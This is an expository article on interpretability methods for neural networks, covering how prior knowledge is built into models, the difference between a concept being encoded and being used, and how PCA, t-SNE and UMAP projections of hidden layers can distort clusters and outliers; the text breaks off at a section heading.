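# Visualising prior knowledge in neural networks and checking that it is used

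## What it means for a network to encode and to use prior knowledge

A neural network computes an output, such as a diagnosis or the next word of a sentence, by passing its input through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products and usually applies a simple function to each sum, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The resulting list becomes the input of the next layer. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs fit a large set of examples. The designers choose how many layers to use and how large to make them, but they usually do not decide what any number in the middle of the network stands for.

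The *activation vector* of a layer is the list of numbers it produces for one input. A layer with 512 units produces 512 numbers, which mark one point in a 512-dimensional space. Ten thousand inputs give ten thousand points, which together form the layer's *representation*. Nobody can look at 512 dimensions, so researchers reduce the points to two or three dimensions (a *projection*), colour each point by some known property of its input, and look for a pattern. In a network that reads patient records, the points for heart patients might fall on one side of the picture and those for lung patients on the other. This would be evidence that the network separates heart disease from lung disease, but very weak evidence that it bases its diagnoses on the difference. A network with only two hidden units can show why.

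### How knowledge gets into a network

In *Informed Machine Learning*, von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019) define knowledge as validated information about relations between entities in certain contexts. They call it *prior* knowledge if it exists beforehand and independently of the learning algorithm. Examples include physical laws, logic rules, simulation results and ontologies. An *ontology* is a structured list of a field's concepts and their relations, often ordered from general to specific, as in a catalogue of diseases. A *concept* is a single property that people in the field have a name for and can label in an input, such as a disease category or the colour of a bird's wing.

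Informed machine learning is training that combines data with a separate, formal source of prior knowledge. Von Rueden and colleagues found four places where the knowledge can enter. One is the training data. For example, a physical model of a lake can simulate the water temperature, and the network can take the simulated values as an extra input alongside the real measurements, so it only has to learn where the simulation is wrong. Another is the structure of the model. In the knowledge-based networks of the 1990s, designers turned each part of a logic rule into a unit, with positive weights for the conditions the rule required and negative weights for those it negated. They then added spare units, perturbed all the weights, and trained the network on data.

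Knowledge can also enter through the learning algorithm. Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is, and designers can add a term for broken knowledge:

loss = λ₁ · (error on the labels) + λ₂ · (penalty for complexity) + λ₃ · (violation of prior knowledge)

The three λ's set how much each part counts. Water in a lake does not get less dense with depth, so for two depths d₁ < d₂ the density must satisfy ρ(d₁) ≤ ρ(d₂). A suitable penalty is max(0, ρ(d₁) − ρ(d₂)), which is zero when the predicted densities satisfy this constraint and otherwise grows with the size of the violation. The term needs no labels, because it compares the network's predictions only with each other. The last place prior knowledge can enter is a check on the finished model, where engineers discard or flag predictions that contradict a known constraint.

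These routes differ in how far they constrain the hidden layers. The later weights may make no use of a simulated temperature. The density penalty acts on predictions, so a network can satisfy it without any hidden quantity that corresponds to the law. A final check does not change the network. Only the structural route attaches names to hidden units, and training can then move the weights away from what the names suggest. *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (Beckh, Müller and colleagues, 2021) describes a network in which each unit stands for a gene or for an entry in an ontology of gene functions, with connections along known biological influences, and calls such a network easily intelligible. The wiring diagram is certainly easy to understand, but whether a unit still carries information about the process on its label after training depends on the trained weights and cannot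 be determined from the label.

Networks also learn concepts from data without being given labels for them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how researchers in 2015 and 2016 examined the individual units of recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a hidden state along. The researchers found units that tracked quotation marks, brackets, line length and negation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) illustrates the search for such knowledge with a popular later example, Othello-GPT, a network trained on the moves of the board game Othello.

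Good output doesn't guarantee that this has happened. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the orbits of planets, which it did very accurately. When they trained it further to output the force on a planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravitation. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), the forces failed to emerge in the network's representations even with 20 billion tokens (units of data) of training. An accurate network may have reached its answers some other way, which is a good reason to look inside it and to be precise about what one expects to see there.

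### Four claims about a concept

"The network has learned the ontology" can mean at least four different things about each concept in it. In rising order of what they assert:

1. The concept is *encoded*: an observer can recover its value from the representation.
2. The concept organises the layout of the points, so that inputs which share it lie closer together than inputs which do not.
3. The network *uses* the concept: changing it inside the network, with the rest held fixed, changes the output.
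4. The network uses the concept correctly: the output changes in the way that the field's knowledge says it should.

To show that a concept is encoded, researchers label a set of inputs, train a small model called a probe to predict the label from the activation vectors, and test the probe on new inputs. The result means little unless they also state how powerful the probe is. The pixels of a photograph already determine which animal it shows, so a strong enough probe could identify the animal from the raw image, without the network. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the retina, whose signals contain the identity of an object in a form that a simple weighted sum cannot read out. A network's layers can make information about the input easier to read out, but they cannot add to it. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes and compare the score with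 a *control*, such as a probe trained on random labels. A low score is harder to interpret. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, observes that people often take it to mean that the concept is absent. Barez and colleagues list that inference among the inappropriate uses of probing, since the probe may just be too weak.

To test a claim about layout, researchers measure the distance between the activation vectors of each pair of inputs, in the full space and not in the flattened picture. They then check whether pairs that share the concept are closer than pairs that differ in it. This method is closely related to probing. Baker and colleagues point out that the pairwise distances are enough to predict how well a linear decoder could separate any two groups of inputs. Neither method involves the network's output, so they can't show that the network uses what it encodes.

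To show that a network uses a concept, a researcher has to overwrite the concept in the middle of a run, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the output changes. Finding the concept in a layer isn't enough, because it can be left over from earlier processing and no later layer may read it. Neuroscientists have long used this standard. Part of the evidence that one area of a monkey's visual cortex represents motion is that interfering with the area alters the monkey's judgements of motion. Use is also relative to a task. Harding's criterion, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, concerns whether a system uses information about a property to perform one particular task. A network may well use a patient's age to predict one disease but not another.

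Holding the rest fixed, as the definition requires, is hard. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) stresses in its survey of earlier work that an intervention has to remove or alter the concept completely while sparing unrelated information. Barez and colleagues also warn that an unchanged output does not prove that the network did not use the information. If a layer holds two copies of a concept and either one is enough to produce the answer, erasing one leaves the output unchanged.

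Showing that a network uses a concept correctly also requires a prediction from the field, written down before the test, about which way the output should move. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, retells a case from Caruana and colleagues, whose model of death from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withheld from asthmatic patients the treatment that produced the pattern. Asthma was an input to that model and not a hidden concept, but a network can also use a hidden concept in a way that no doctor would accept for the decision being made. Baker and colleagues call this "misuse". It is like a person wearing prism glasses who has good information about where an object is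 but still reaches to the side of it.

### A network with two hidden numbers

Take a network that decides whether a photograph shows a camel. Its last hidden layer has two units, and its activation vector is (c, s). The concept c is +1 if the animal is a camel and −1 if it is not. The other cue, s, is +1 if the background is desert and −1 if it is not. The output is

y = 0·c + 2·s

and a positive y means "camel".

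Suppose first that the four combinations of animal and background are equally common. The points sit at the corners of a square. A plot coloured by c shows all the camels on the right and all the other animals on the left, with a clear gap between them. A probe that reads the first number recovers c every time. Two photographs that differ only in the animal lie 2 apart, as do two that differ only in the background, so the concept shapes the layout as much as the background does. But flipping c from +1 to −1 for a camel in the desert leaves the output at 2, so the network encodes the concept perfectly without using it.

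In such balanced data an attentive observer could find this out without touching the network, since the average output is zero for camels and zero for other animals. Real collections of photographs are rarely balanced. Let c and s agree in 90% of the data, so that most camels stand in the desert and most other animals do not. The average output for camels is then

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.6

and for other animals it is −1.6. The network gives the right answer nine times out of ten. A plot coloured by concept and a plot coloured by output look almost the same, and anyone who compares them will say that the output follows the concept. Flip c by hand, and still nothing happens. The weights have not changed at all; the agreement is a property of the photographs.

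Testing the network on images of camels on grass would reveal that it relies on the background, because it gets every one of them wrong. But someone would only think to run that test if they already suspected the background. Nobody has a complete list of the cues that might correlate with a concept in a layer of several hundred numbers.

Small changes to the example show that the four claims are only loosely connected. If the output is y = −1·c + 2·s, its average in the same 90% data is 0.6 for camels and −0.6 for the rest, so it appears to rise with the concept. But changing c from −1 to +1 *lowers* the output by 2, so the network uses the concept in the wrong direction even though the plot and the averages look right. A network can also use a concept that is not prominent in the layout. If the activation vector is (0.1c, s) and the output is 20 times the first number, c alone decides the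 answer. With balanced data, however, c accounts for only about 1% of the spread of the points, and a picture of the layer shows the backgrounds and hardly a trace of the animals.

Something close to the first version of this happens in practice. Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied image classifiers that did badly when the background didn't match the object. The networks had often learned the object's features, but the final layer could put a high weight on the background. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the earlier layers, retrained only the last one on a small set of images in which background and object were unrelated, and got a classifier that relied mainly on the object. In the camel example, this amounts to replacing the weights (0, 2) with something nearer (2, 0). A real network's weight on the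 right feature need not be zero before retraining, but Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, note extreme cases in which networks ignored the relevant features altogether and scored zero on the images where the shortcut failed.

### An early verdict on looking at activations

Researchers had found limits to visualisation well before these results. Hupkes and colleagues (2017), in *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure*, trained small recurrent networks to solve arithmetic written out in words, with nested brackets, and then investigated how the best one did it. One possible strategy was to keep a running total and a "mode", which records whether to add or subtract the next number. They plotted the activations of all 15 hidden units while the network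 read three expressions. Two units changed sharply whenever the mode switched from plus to minus. The weights between the hidden layer and the answer showed that one of these units lowered the predicted answer, while the other was "hardly involved". That second unit looks much like c in the example above, although in a recurrent network a unit with a small output weight can still affect the answer through later steps.

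Hupkes and colleagues found it hard to draw definite conclusions from such plots. Nobody can inspect thousands of examples by eye, and the method misses information spread over several units. They therefore trained simple linear probes, which they called diagnostic classifiers, to predict what each candidate strategy would have to keep track of. The running total fitted well, with a correlation of 0.95 between predicted and expected values, compared with 0.52 for a strategy that works out each bracket separately. They recommended the technique for cases "when visualisation alone is not sufficient". They also took a high score as a sign that the network *computes* the information, but the score shows only that the network encodes the running total, not whether its answer depends on it. According to Barez and colleagues, Giulianelli and others were the first to show, a year later, that a trained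 probe could be used to steer what a network does.

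## How hidden activations are turned into a picture

A picture of a hidden layer depends on the network and on choices made after training: which inputs to run, which layer to record, how to scale the numbers, how to flatten them to two dimensions and how to colour the points. *Spatial Induction Heads* (Kazemian, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) documents most of these choices well enough to serve as an example. It describes small transformers trained on cellular automata. The simplest cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible *configurations*, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The network receives the first four time steps of a 16-cell row as one sequence of symbols and has to predict the remaining steps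 without being given the rule.

Kazemian and colleagues worked out how a two-layer network could solve this. The first layer collects the states of the three cells that decide the next value. The second finds earlier places in the sequence with the same configuration and copies the value that followed. If a network works this way, the configuration should be easy to read out after the first layer, and the predicted value after the second.

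### Choosing inputs, a layer and a position

For their plots, Kazemian and colleagues ran the network on 6,000 sequences from rules it had not been trained on. They kept 800 points for each of the eight configurations, or 6,400 in all. Within each configuration, the correct next value was 0 for half of the points and 1 for the other half, which is possible because different rules can give different next values for the same configuration. As in the balanced version of the camel example, configuration and correct next value are unrelated in the sample, so if the points group by one, the other can't be the reason.

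The choice of inputs can also change the projection. Hoyt and Owen (2021), in *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, plotted the layers of a network that sorts photographs into ten classes. When they computed the plot's axes from all ten classes, the planes, cars, ships and trucks overlapped heavily. Computing the axes from those four classes alone gave a better view of the same images in the same layers.

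The picture depends on which layer is plotted. Hoyt and Owen also studied a 177-layer network that classifies pictures of clothing. Up to layer 49, the bags formed two widely separated clusters, one of purses with a raised handle and the other of clutches and satchels. The clusters had joined by about layer 91 and seemed to have merged by the last few layers plotted. Training did not reward the network for telling the two kinds of bag apart. A plot of only the last layers would not have shown that earlier layers had separated them.

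A transformer has an activation vector for every token at every layer, so text also requires a choice of position. In a network that predicts the next token, the vector at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it. For their probes, Kazemian and colleagues used the vector one position before the cell in question, because that is where the network predicts the cell. One position later, the network is predicting the next cell, which has different neighbours, so the labels would not match the vectors. Another option is to average over all positions, as *Finding Concept Representations in Neural Networks with Self-Organizing Maps* (d'Aquin, 2023) does for a network that processes biographies. This gives one vector per text but dilutes a concept that appears at only a few words.

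The researcher then stacks the vectors into a matrix X, with one row per input and one column per unit. Each layer of the automaton network has an attention step, which lets a position use information from earlier ones, and a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. Both add their results to a running total of 128 numbers. Kazemian and colleagues recorded this total at the start and after each attention step and each feed-forward network, which gave five matrices of 6,400 rows and 128 columns.

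### Scaling the numbers

Projections work from variances or distances, and units with large values dominate both. In the camel network with activation vector (0.1c, s), the difference between backgrounds therefore makes the difference between animals hard to see. Dividing each unit by its standard deviation puts the same points at the corners of a square, with the animals as far apart as the backgrounds, although the network hasn't changed. The rescaled picture is more useful here because the small unit determines the answer. In other networks the small unit may carry only noise, which rescaling amplifies to the scale of the other units.

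Some researchers divide each activation vector by its length, or use the cosine distance, so that only the vector's direction counts. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) note in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that multiplying the whole activation matrix by one constant does not affect t-SNE. This scaling changes only the units on the axes of a principal component plot.

### Principal component analysis

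Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the points vary most. Subtract from each column of X its mean, and let C = XᵀX/n be the covariance matrix of the n points. The first direction is the vector of length 1 that maximises the variance of the points along it:

w₁ = the w with ‖w‖ = 1 that maximises wᵀCw

The second direction, w₂, maximises the same quantity among all directions at right angles to w₁, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of C, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance along its direction. The plot places an input with centred activation vector x at (xᵀw₁, xᵀw₂). It retains a fraction (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d) of the total variance, where d is the number of units.

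PCA projects the points onto the plane that keeps the most variance. This projection can shrink distances but never stretch them, so two points that are far apart in the plot are at least that far apart in the full space, but two that overlap may be far apart in a direction that the plot leaves out. Hoyt and Owen point out that PCA gives the same result every time, and that new inputs can be plotted on the existing axes without moving the points already there.

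PCA often serves as a first step too. Kazemian and colleagues used it to reduce 128 dimensions to 50 before running t-SNE, and Hoyt and Owen also reduced theirs to 50. This saves computation and removes directions in which the activations barely vary. But if the network represents a concept only in the directions that PCA drops, no later step can recover it.

### t-SNE

t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, or t-SNE, keeps neighbours together and largely gives up on long distances. It first turns the distances from each point i into affinities, using a bell curve centred on that point:

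p(j|i) = exp(−‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(−‖xₖ − xᵢ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

Each point's affinities add up to 1. The width σᵢ varies by point, and the user controls it through a setting called *perplexity*. For each point, the algorithm finds the width at which the entropy of the affinities equals log₂(perplexity). A point with equal affinity to exactly 30 others and none to the rest would have a perplexity of 30, so the setting is roughly the number of neighbours with substantial affinity to a point. The width is larger where points are sparse and smaller where they are dense, which removes much of the difference in density before the algorithm draws anything.

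The two affinities of each pair are then combined into Pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n. In the map, where point i has the position yᵢ, t-SNE measures affinity with a different curve, a Student-t distribution:

Qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖ≠ₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

The Student-t curve falls off much more slowly than the bell curve. Ignoring the normalising sums, two points three bell-widths apart in the full space have an affinity of exp(−4.5), or about 0.011. The Student-t curve gives the same value when the points are 9.4 units apart in the map. Moderate distances therefore become large ones, which makes room for the many neighbours a point can have in a high-dimensional space. This also makes the width of a gap in the map a poor guide to the gap in the data. Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE can draw clear clusters from points that are barely clustered.

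Finally, the algorithm moves the points around to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the map's affinities are from the original ones:

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ≠ⱼ Pᵢⱼ log(Pᵢⱼ / Qᵢⱼ)

Placing two close neighbours far apart adds a lot to the sum, because Pᵢⱼ is large and Qᵢⱼ is small. A pair with almost no affinity in the full space adds next to nothing directly and affects the sum mainly through the normalising term in Q. Many layouts cannot be improved by any small movement of the points, and which one the algorithm reaches depends on the starting positions.

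Kazemian and colleagues set the perplexity to 30, started from a PCA layout, ran 1,000 iterations and fixed the random seed at 42. Each configuration has 800 points, so a point's effective neighbourhood covers less than 4% of its own group, and the map could easily split one configuration into several clusters. With a higher perplexity, each neighbourhood would cover more of the group.

### UMAP

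Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) also preserves neighbourhoods, but it begins with a graph. *UMAP* (2018), the paper that introduced the method, describes two phases. The algorithm first links each point to its k nearest neighbours and gives each link a weight:

w(i→j) = exp(−max(0, d(xᵢ, xⱼ) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

Here d is the distance and ρᵢ is the distance from point i to its nearest neighbour, so the link to that neighbour always has weight 1 and every point is connected to at least one other. The algorithm chooses σᵢ so that the k weights add up to log₂ k, which is 4 for k = 16. The link from i to j can have a different weight from the link from j to i, so UMAP combines the two weights a and b into a + b − ab, which gives 0.9 for weights of 0.8 and 0.5.

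In the second phase UMAP lays the graph out in two dimensions. Linked points attract each other in proportion to the weight of the link, and points also push away others picked at random. The forces come from a cross-entropy between the link weights w and the similarities v in the map, where v = 1 / (1 + a‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²ᵇ) and a and b are now two constants that set the shape of the curve:

Σ [ w log(w/v) + (1 − w) log((1 − w)/(1 − v)) ]

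The first part of the sum penalises linked points that lie far apart, and the second part penalises unlinked points that lie close together. According to *MAPLE* (2026), a paper that proposes an improved version of UMAP, earlier work by Damrich and Hamprecht showed that the random sampling makes this second part, the repulsion, much weaker in practice than in the formula. The layout then depends more on the links, so any mistake in the graph affects the picture directly.

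The two most important settings are k and the minimum distance. A small k captures fine detail but tends to break the data into many separate pieces. Increasing k brings out the overall shape but averages the detail away. The minimum distance controls how tightly points can pack in the map, so a compact clump in a UMAP plot may result from a low minimum distance.

### Colouring the points

PCA, t-SNE and UMAP in their standard forms do not use the concept labels, though some other projections do. If points of one colour end up together, the grouping must come from the activations. The choice of colours still affects what a viewer notices. Kazemian and colleagues coloured each map twice, once by configuration and once by output value, and drew the points in random order so that one colour would not cover the others.

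The points cluster by configuration after the first layer's feed-forward step and by output value after the second layer's attention step, which matches the theory. Kazemian and colleagues still call the plots "qualitative visualizations" and warn that a lack of clear clusters does not mean the information is absent. They rely on linear probes to show that the network encodes the configuration. To test whether it uses the relevant cells, they blocked the first layer's attention to them, and accuracy fell. Blocking attention to the same number of random cells had little effect.

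### Why maps of different layers do not line up

Kazemian and colleagues embedded each of the five stages separately, so a cluster's position in one t-SNE map can't be compared with its position in another. The t-SNE objective depends only on the distances between points in the map, so rotating or mirroring a map leaves it exactly as good. Clusters that are far apart also hardly constrain each other, and a small change in the data can move one of them to the other side of the map. Fixing the seed makes each map reproducible but doesn't align the maps with each other. Readers can compare which points are neighbours at each stage.

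Rauber, Fadel and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, needed the maps of different layers to line up so that they could draw the path of each input through the network. Rotating finished maps does not align them when whole clusters have changed places. They tried starting each map from the previous one, but the later maps then had a head start in the optimisation and looked better for that reason alone. They finally started every map from the same layout, a t-SNE projection of the first layer. To follow one layer during training, they projected its activations from six stages together, as 12,000 points in one shared space.

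### What the plots revealed to network designers

Rauber and colleagues used projections of hidden layers to find out what was wrong with a network, whereas earlier published projections had mostly illustrated that a network worked. They ran t-SNE on 2,000 test images at a time and scored each map by its "neighbourhood hit", the average share of a point's six nearest neighbours in the map that belong to its class.

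The researchers were surprised to find that the last hidden layer of an untrained network for handwritten digits already separated the digits well, with a neighbourhood hit of 84%. The raw pixels scored 89%, and the same layer scored 98% after training. The digits look different enough that random weights preserve most of the grouping, so clearly separated groups in a plot of a trained network don't prove that training separated them. For photographs of house numbers, a harder task, training raised the last layer's score from 21% to 67%, while the first layer of the trained network reached only 53%.

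The house numbers also led to a practical improvement. Each digit formed two clusters, and Rauber and colleagues found that one contained dark digits on a light background and the other light digits on a dark background. This difference is irrelevant to the task, so they filtered the images to leave only the edges and retrained the networks. The double clusters disappeared, and accuracy rose by 4 percentage points from 77% in a simple network and by 0.65 points from 94% in a convolutional one, the type usually used for images. The gain fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because an edge filter also removes colour and shading. Other researchers already knew that normalising contrast could help on this dataset, though not for this reason.

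Nobody had labelled the images as light or dark, and someone would have had to think of that concept before probing for it. The main attraction of such plots is still that they can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for. In *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) trained a network to tell real events in the sky from image artefacts, and plots of its hidden layer revealed subclasses among the artefacts. They too describe such analyses as primarily qualitative.

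### Self-organising maps

A self-organising map replaces the scatterplot with a grid and makes it easy to attach a number to a concept. Each cell holds a vector of the same length as the activation vectors. For each activation vector, the algorithm finds the cell with the most similar vector and moves that cell's vector towards the activation vector. It also moves the vectors of the surrounding cells, but by less. After many rounds, neighbouring cells represent similar activations.

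D'Aquin trained a 15 × 15 grid on each layer of a network that reads a painter's biography and predicts whether a major museum shows the painter's work. He counted how often each cell was the best match, first for all painters (the base map) and then for the painters who share a concept, such as a nationality or an artistic movement. The score of the concept is the relative entropy between the two maps:

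score = Σ p(u) log(p(u) / q(u)), summed over the cells u

where p(u) is the share of the concept's painters in cell u and q(u) the share of all painters. It is zero if the concept's painters are spread like everyone else. If they occupy only cells that hold a tenth of all painters, and are spread within those cells like everyone else there, it is log 10, or about 2.3. D'Aquin tested several measures on the two classes that the network had to predict, and this was the only one that rose consistently for both towards the output, from 0.04 to 0.52.

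Rare concepts can score high even when their painters are scattered at random. D'Aquin ranked artistic movements with as few as 21 painters, who can occupy at most 21 of the 225 cells. If all painters were spread evenly over the grid, any 21 picked at random would score at least log(225/21), or about 2.4. A fair ranking would compare each concept with a random group of the same size. Comparing one concept across layers is safer, since the group size stays the same. Painters of abstract art stood out in the layers near the input and much less in the last one. D'Aquin suggests that their biographies use distinctive words that have little effect on the prediction, but he did not test this by intervening on the activations.

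## What a projection can distort, and how to check it

t-SNE and UMAP keep close neighbours together at the expense of other distances. Their plots can therefore mislead a viewer about how many groups there are, how far apart they are, which inputs are unusual, and whether one group blends gradually into another.

People often look at such plots expecting to see a particular pattern. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), which covers biology, chemistry, physics and business, found that researchers use them both to explore data and to confirm hypotheses, in ways that may lead to bias or spurious interpretations. One American project to sequence the genomes of a million volunteers used a UMAP plot coloured by self-reported race. Critics objected that its neat clusters falsely implied that race is biologically determined, and Nylund, Correll and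 Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, call the clusters an artefact of UMAP. A researcher who colours a hidden layer by the categories of a medical ontology runs the same risk, because the plot can separate the expected groups much more sharply than the activations do.

### Why t-SNE exaggerates clusters

t-SNE turns the squared distance d² from point i to another point into an affinity proportional to exp(−d²/2σᵢ²), then divides by the sum of these values over all the other points. Suppose that every squared distance between two different points grows by the same constant C:

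exp(−(d² + C)/2σᵢ²) = exp(−C/2σᵢ²) · exp(−d²/2σᵢ²)

The factor exp(−C/2σᵢ²) is the same for every other point, so it appears in every term of the sum and cancels. The affinities are therefore unchanged at any width σᵢ, and the algorithm picks the same width for a given perplexity. Because the data influence the optimisation only through the affinities, t-SNE can produce the same set of maps as before, and a run from the same starting layout gives the same picture.

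We can construct points with the enlarged distances by adding one new coordinate for each point, equal to √(C/2) for that point and zero for all the others. Any two points then differ by √(C/2) in two of the new coordinates, which adds C/2 + C/2 = C to their squared distance.

To see how much this can hide, take two groups of points, with a distance of 1 between any two points in the same group and 3 between points in different groups. A common measure of separation is the silhouette score. For one point it is

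s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other members of its own group and b the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The score of a dataset is the average over its points. It is close to 1 for tight, distant groups, near 0 for groups with hardly any separation, and negative for groups that overlap. Here it is (3 − 1)/3, or about 0.67.

Now let C = 100. The squared distances rise from 1 to 101 and from 9 to 109, so the distances become about 10.05 and 10.44. The silhouette score falls to (10.44 − 10.05)/10.44, or about 0.04. Points in different groups were three times as far apart as points in the same group, but now they are only 4% farther apart. t-SNE can produce the same set of plots from either dataset.

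Bergam and colleagues prove this in general. They start with any dataset that falls into groups of at least two points and has a well-defined silhouette score. For any fraction between 0 and 1, they show that another dataset has that fraction of the original's silhouette score but exactly the same possible t-SNE maps at every perplexity. So even a map with perfectly tight, separate clusters doesn't show how strongly the data is clustered. They also built such an "impostor" for a well-known set of measurements on 2,638 blood cells in 50 dimensions. Its clusters are far weaker than those in the real data, but the two plots are hard to tell apart.

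Many researchers run PCA before t-SNE. PCA discards part of the added coordinates, so the equality is no longer exact, but the problem remains. When Bergam and colleagues tried several levels of PCA on 1,000 points from two clusters in 100 dimensions, datasets with very different cluster strengths still gave similar pictures.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the plot is used to claim. Independent noise in a large number of units adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, much as the extra coordinates do, and Bergam and colleagues accept that ignoring such a shift may help to filter out noise. The groups in the example are still encoded, since a linear probe that gives the new coordinates zero weight can separate them as well as before. But the concept now barely organises the layout, and someone judging from the plot would not notice this.

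### Central points and outliers

Adding a constant also makes all the distances more nearly equal, and t-SNE becomes unstable when they are close to equal. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 equidistant points and got very different pictures by changing the squared distances by about 1% or less. Many high-dimensional datasets have nearly equal distances, so this instability could affect a layer with hundreds of units.

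Adding a single point to high-dimensional data can hide its clusters in a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters clearly. When they added one "poison point" at the mean of the others, the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot but remained visible in a PCA plot.

This happens because in high dimensions the centre is closer to most points than they are to one another. If each of the 2000 coordinates varies independently with a variance of 1, two points in the same cluster are about √4000 ≈ 63 apart, but each is only about √2000 ≈ 45 from the centre of its cluster. When the clusters are close together, the mean of the whole dataset is only a little farther away, so the added point becomes the nearest neighbour of most of the others. It takes up a large part of their affinity, which leaves less for members of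 their own cluster. A low perplexity makes the effect stronger.

The same method works on real activations. Adding 220 points to a set of 2,225 BBC news articles, represented as vectors from a language model, could halve the silhouette score of the t-SNE map with respect to the articles' topics. Bergam and colleagues designed these points to connect articles on different topics, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often ordinary data contain such points.

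Points far from everything else have the opposite problem. A point's affinities add up to 1 however distant its neighbours are, so even an extreme outlier ends up near something in the map. Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by dividing the gap between it and the other points by the diameter of those other points, or by 1 if the diameter is smaller. For large datasets, this ratio can't exceed about 3.3 in any t-SNE map, and in their experiments it seldom exceeded 0.2. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the fraudulent ones apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with the rest.

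A corrupted scan, or a patient with a disease absent from the training data, could therefore appear at the edge of an ordinary cluster. UMAP tends to place outliers even deeper inside the clusters. PCA is better for finding outliers, although many extreme ones can dominate its axes and squeeze the other points together.

### What a clustered plot is still worth

Some clusters in a t-SNE plot do reflect real clusters in the data. Bergam and colleagues describe theorems by Arora and others (2018) and by Linderman and Steinerberger (2019) showing that sufficiently well-separated, roughly spherical clusters in the data appear as separate clusters in the plot. But the theorems don't let a viewer infer strong clusters in the data from a clustered plot, because weak clusters produce one too.

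A plot can also fail to show clusters that exist in the data. Bergam and colleagues also describe work by Yang and others (2021), who presented real datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE did not show even after reasonable tuning. Those clusters did not meet the conditions of the theorems.

Biologists have argued about how much of the structure in their data survives projection to two dimensions. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) accept that two-dimensional plots can reflect broad patterns in the data. But they argue that features that look strong, including whether clusters exist and whether they connect, can be arbitrary distortions, and that a viewer does not know which properties a given plot has preserved. They compare making such plots to forcing the data into the shape of an elephant. In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens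 and Kobak (2024) reply that this conclusion rested on inadequate measures of quality. They agree that t-SNE and UMAP do not preserve distances. But when they measured whether points keep their neighbours and whether cells of the same class stay together, they found that the plots do carry biologically relevant information.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. For a hidden layer coloured by a concept, the measures that Lause and colleagues prefer are relevant to whether inputs with the same concept are neighbours, but they do not help with the width of a gap. Chari and Pachter's complaint applies to any plot without such measurements, because the picture alone does not show which neighbours the projection has kept.

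### When UMAP tears a continuous space

Some concepts vary continuously and have no natural groups, such as a radio signal's signal-to-noise ratio, which compares its strength with that of the background noise. Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, examined a network that decodes the bits in a radio transmission. To look for distinct concepts, they ran a clustering algorithm on summaries of each layer's activations for 40,000 inputs. The algorithm groups points in dense regions and can leave other points outside any cluster.

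Without UMAP, the clustering algorithm put 33,063 inputs in one layer into a single cluster and 52 into seven tiny ones, and left the rest unclustered. After UMAP reduced the same data to five dimensions, the algorithm found 1,014 clusters with the same settings. In the output layer, the number of clusters rose from 139 to 1,176. The 139 were easier to interpret, with some at the low end of the signal-to-noise ratio and some at the high end, while the 1,176 had no clear physical meaning. Tuononen and colleagues suspect that UMAP "tears" the space, a known weakness of the method.

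If the sample happens to be thin in one place, the points on either side may have all their nearest neighbours on their own side. Few or no links in UMAP's graph then cross the thin patch, and the repulsion between unlinked points can push the two sides apart. Tuononen and colleagues did not directly check whether UMAP had separated points that were neighbours in the original activations, so tearing is only suspected in this case.

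Their two-dimensional UMAP plots looked quite different, with the inputs along continuous paths ordered by signal-to-noise ratio. This agrees with how conventional receivers work, since they adapt gradually to the ratio and have no thresholds between separate modes of operation. If Tuononen and colleagues had relied only on the cluster count after UMAP, they might have concluded that the network had learned more than a thousand kinds of signal. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, warn against accepting what UMAP shows without question and advise researchers to validate it experimentally.

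### Different pictures from the same data, and identical wrong ones

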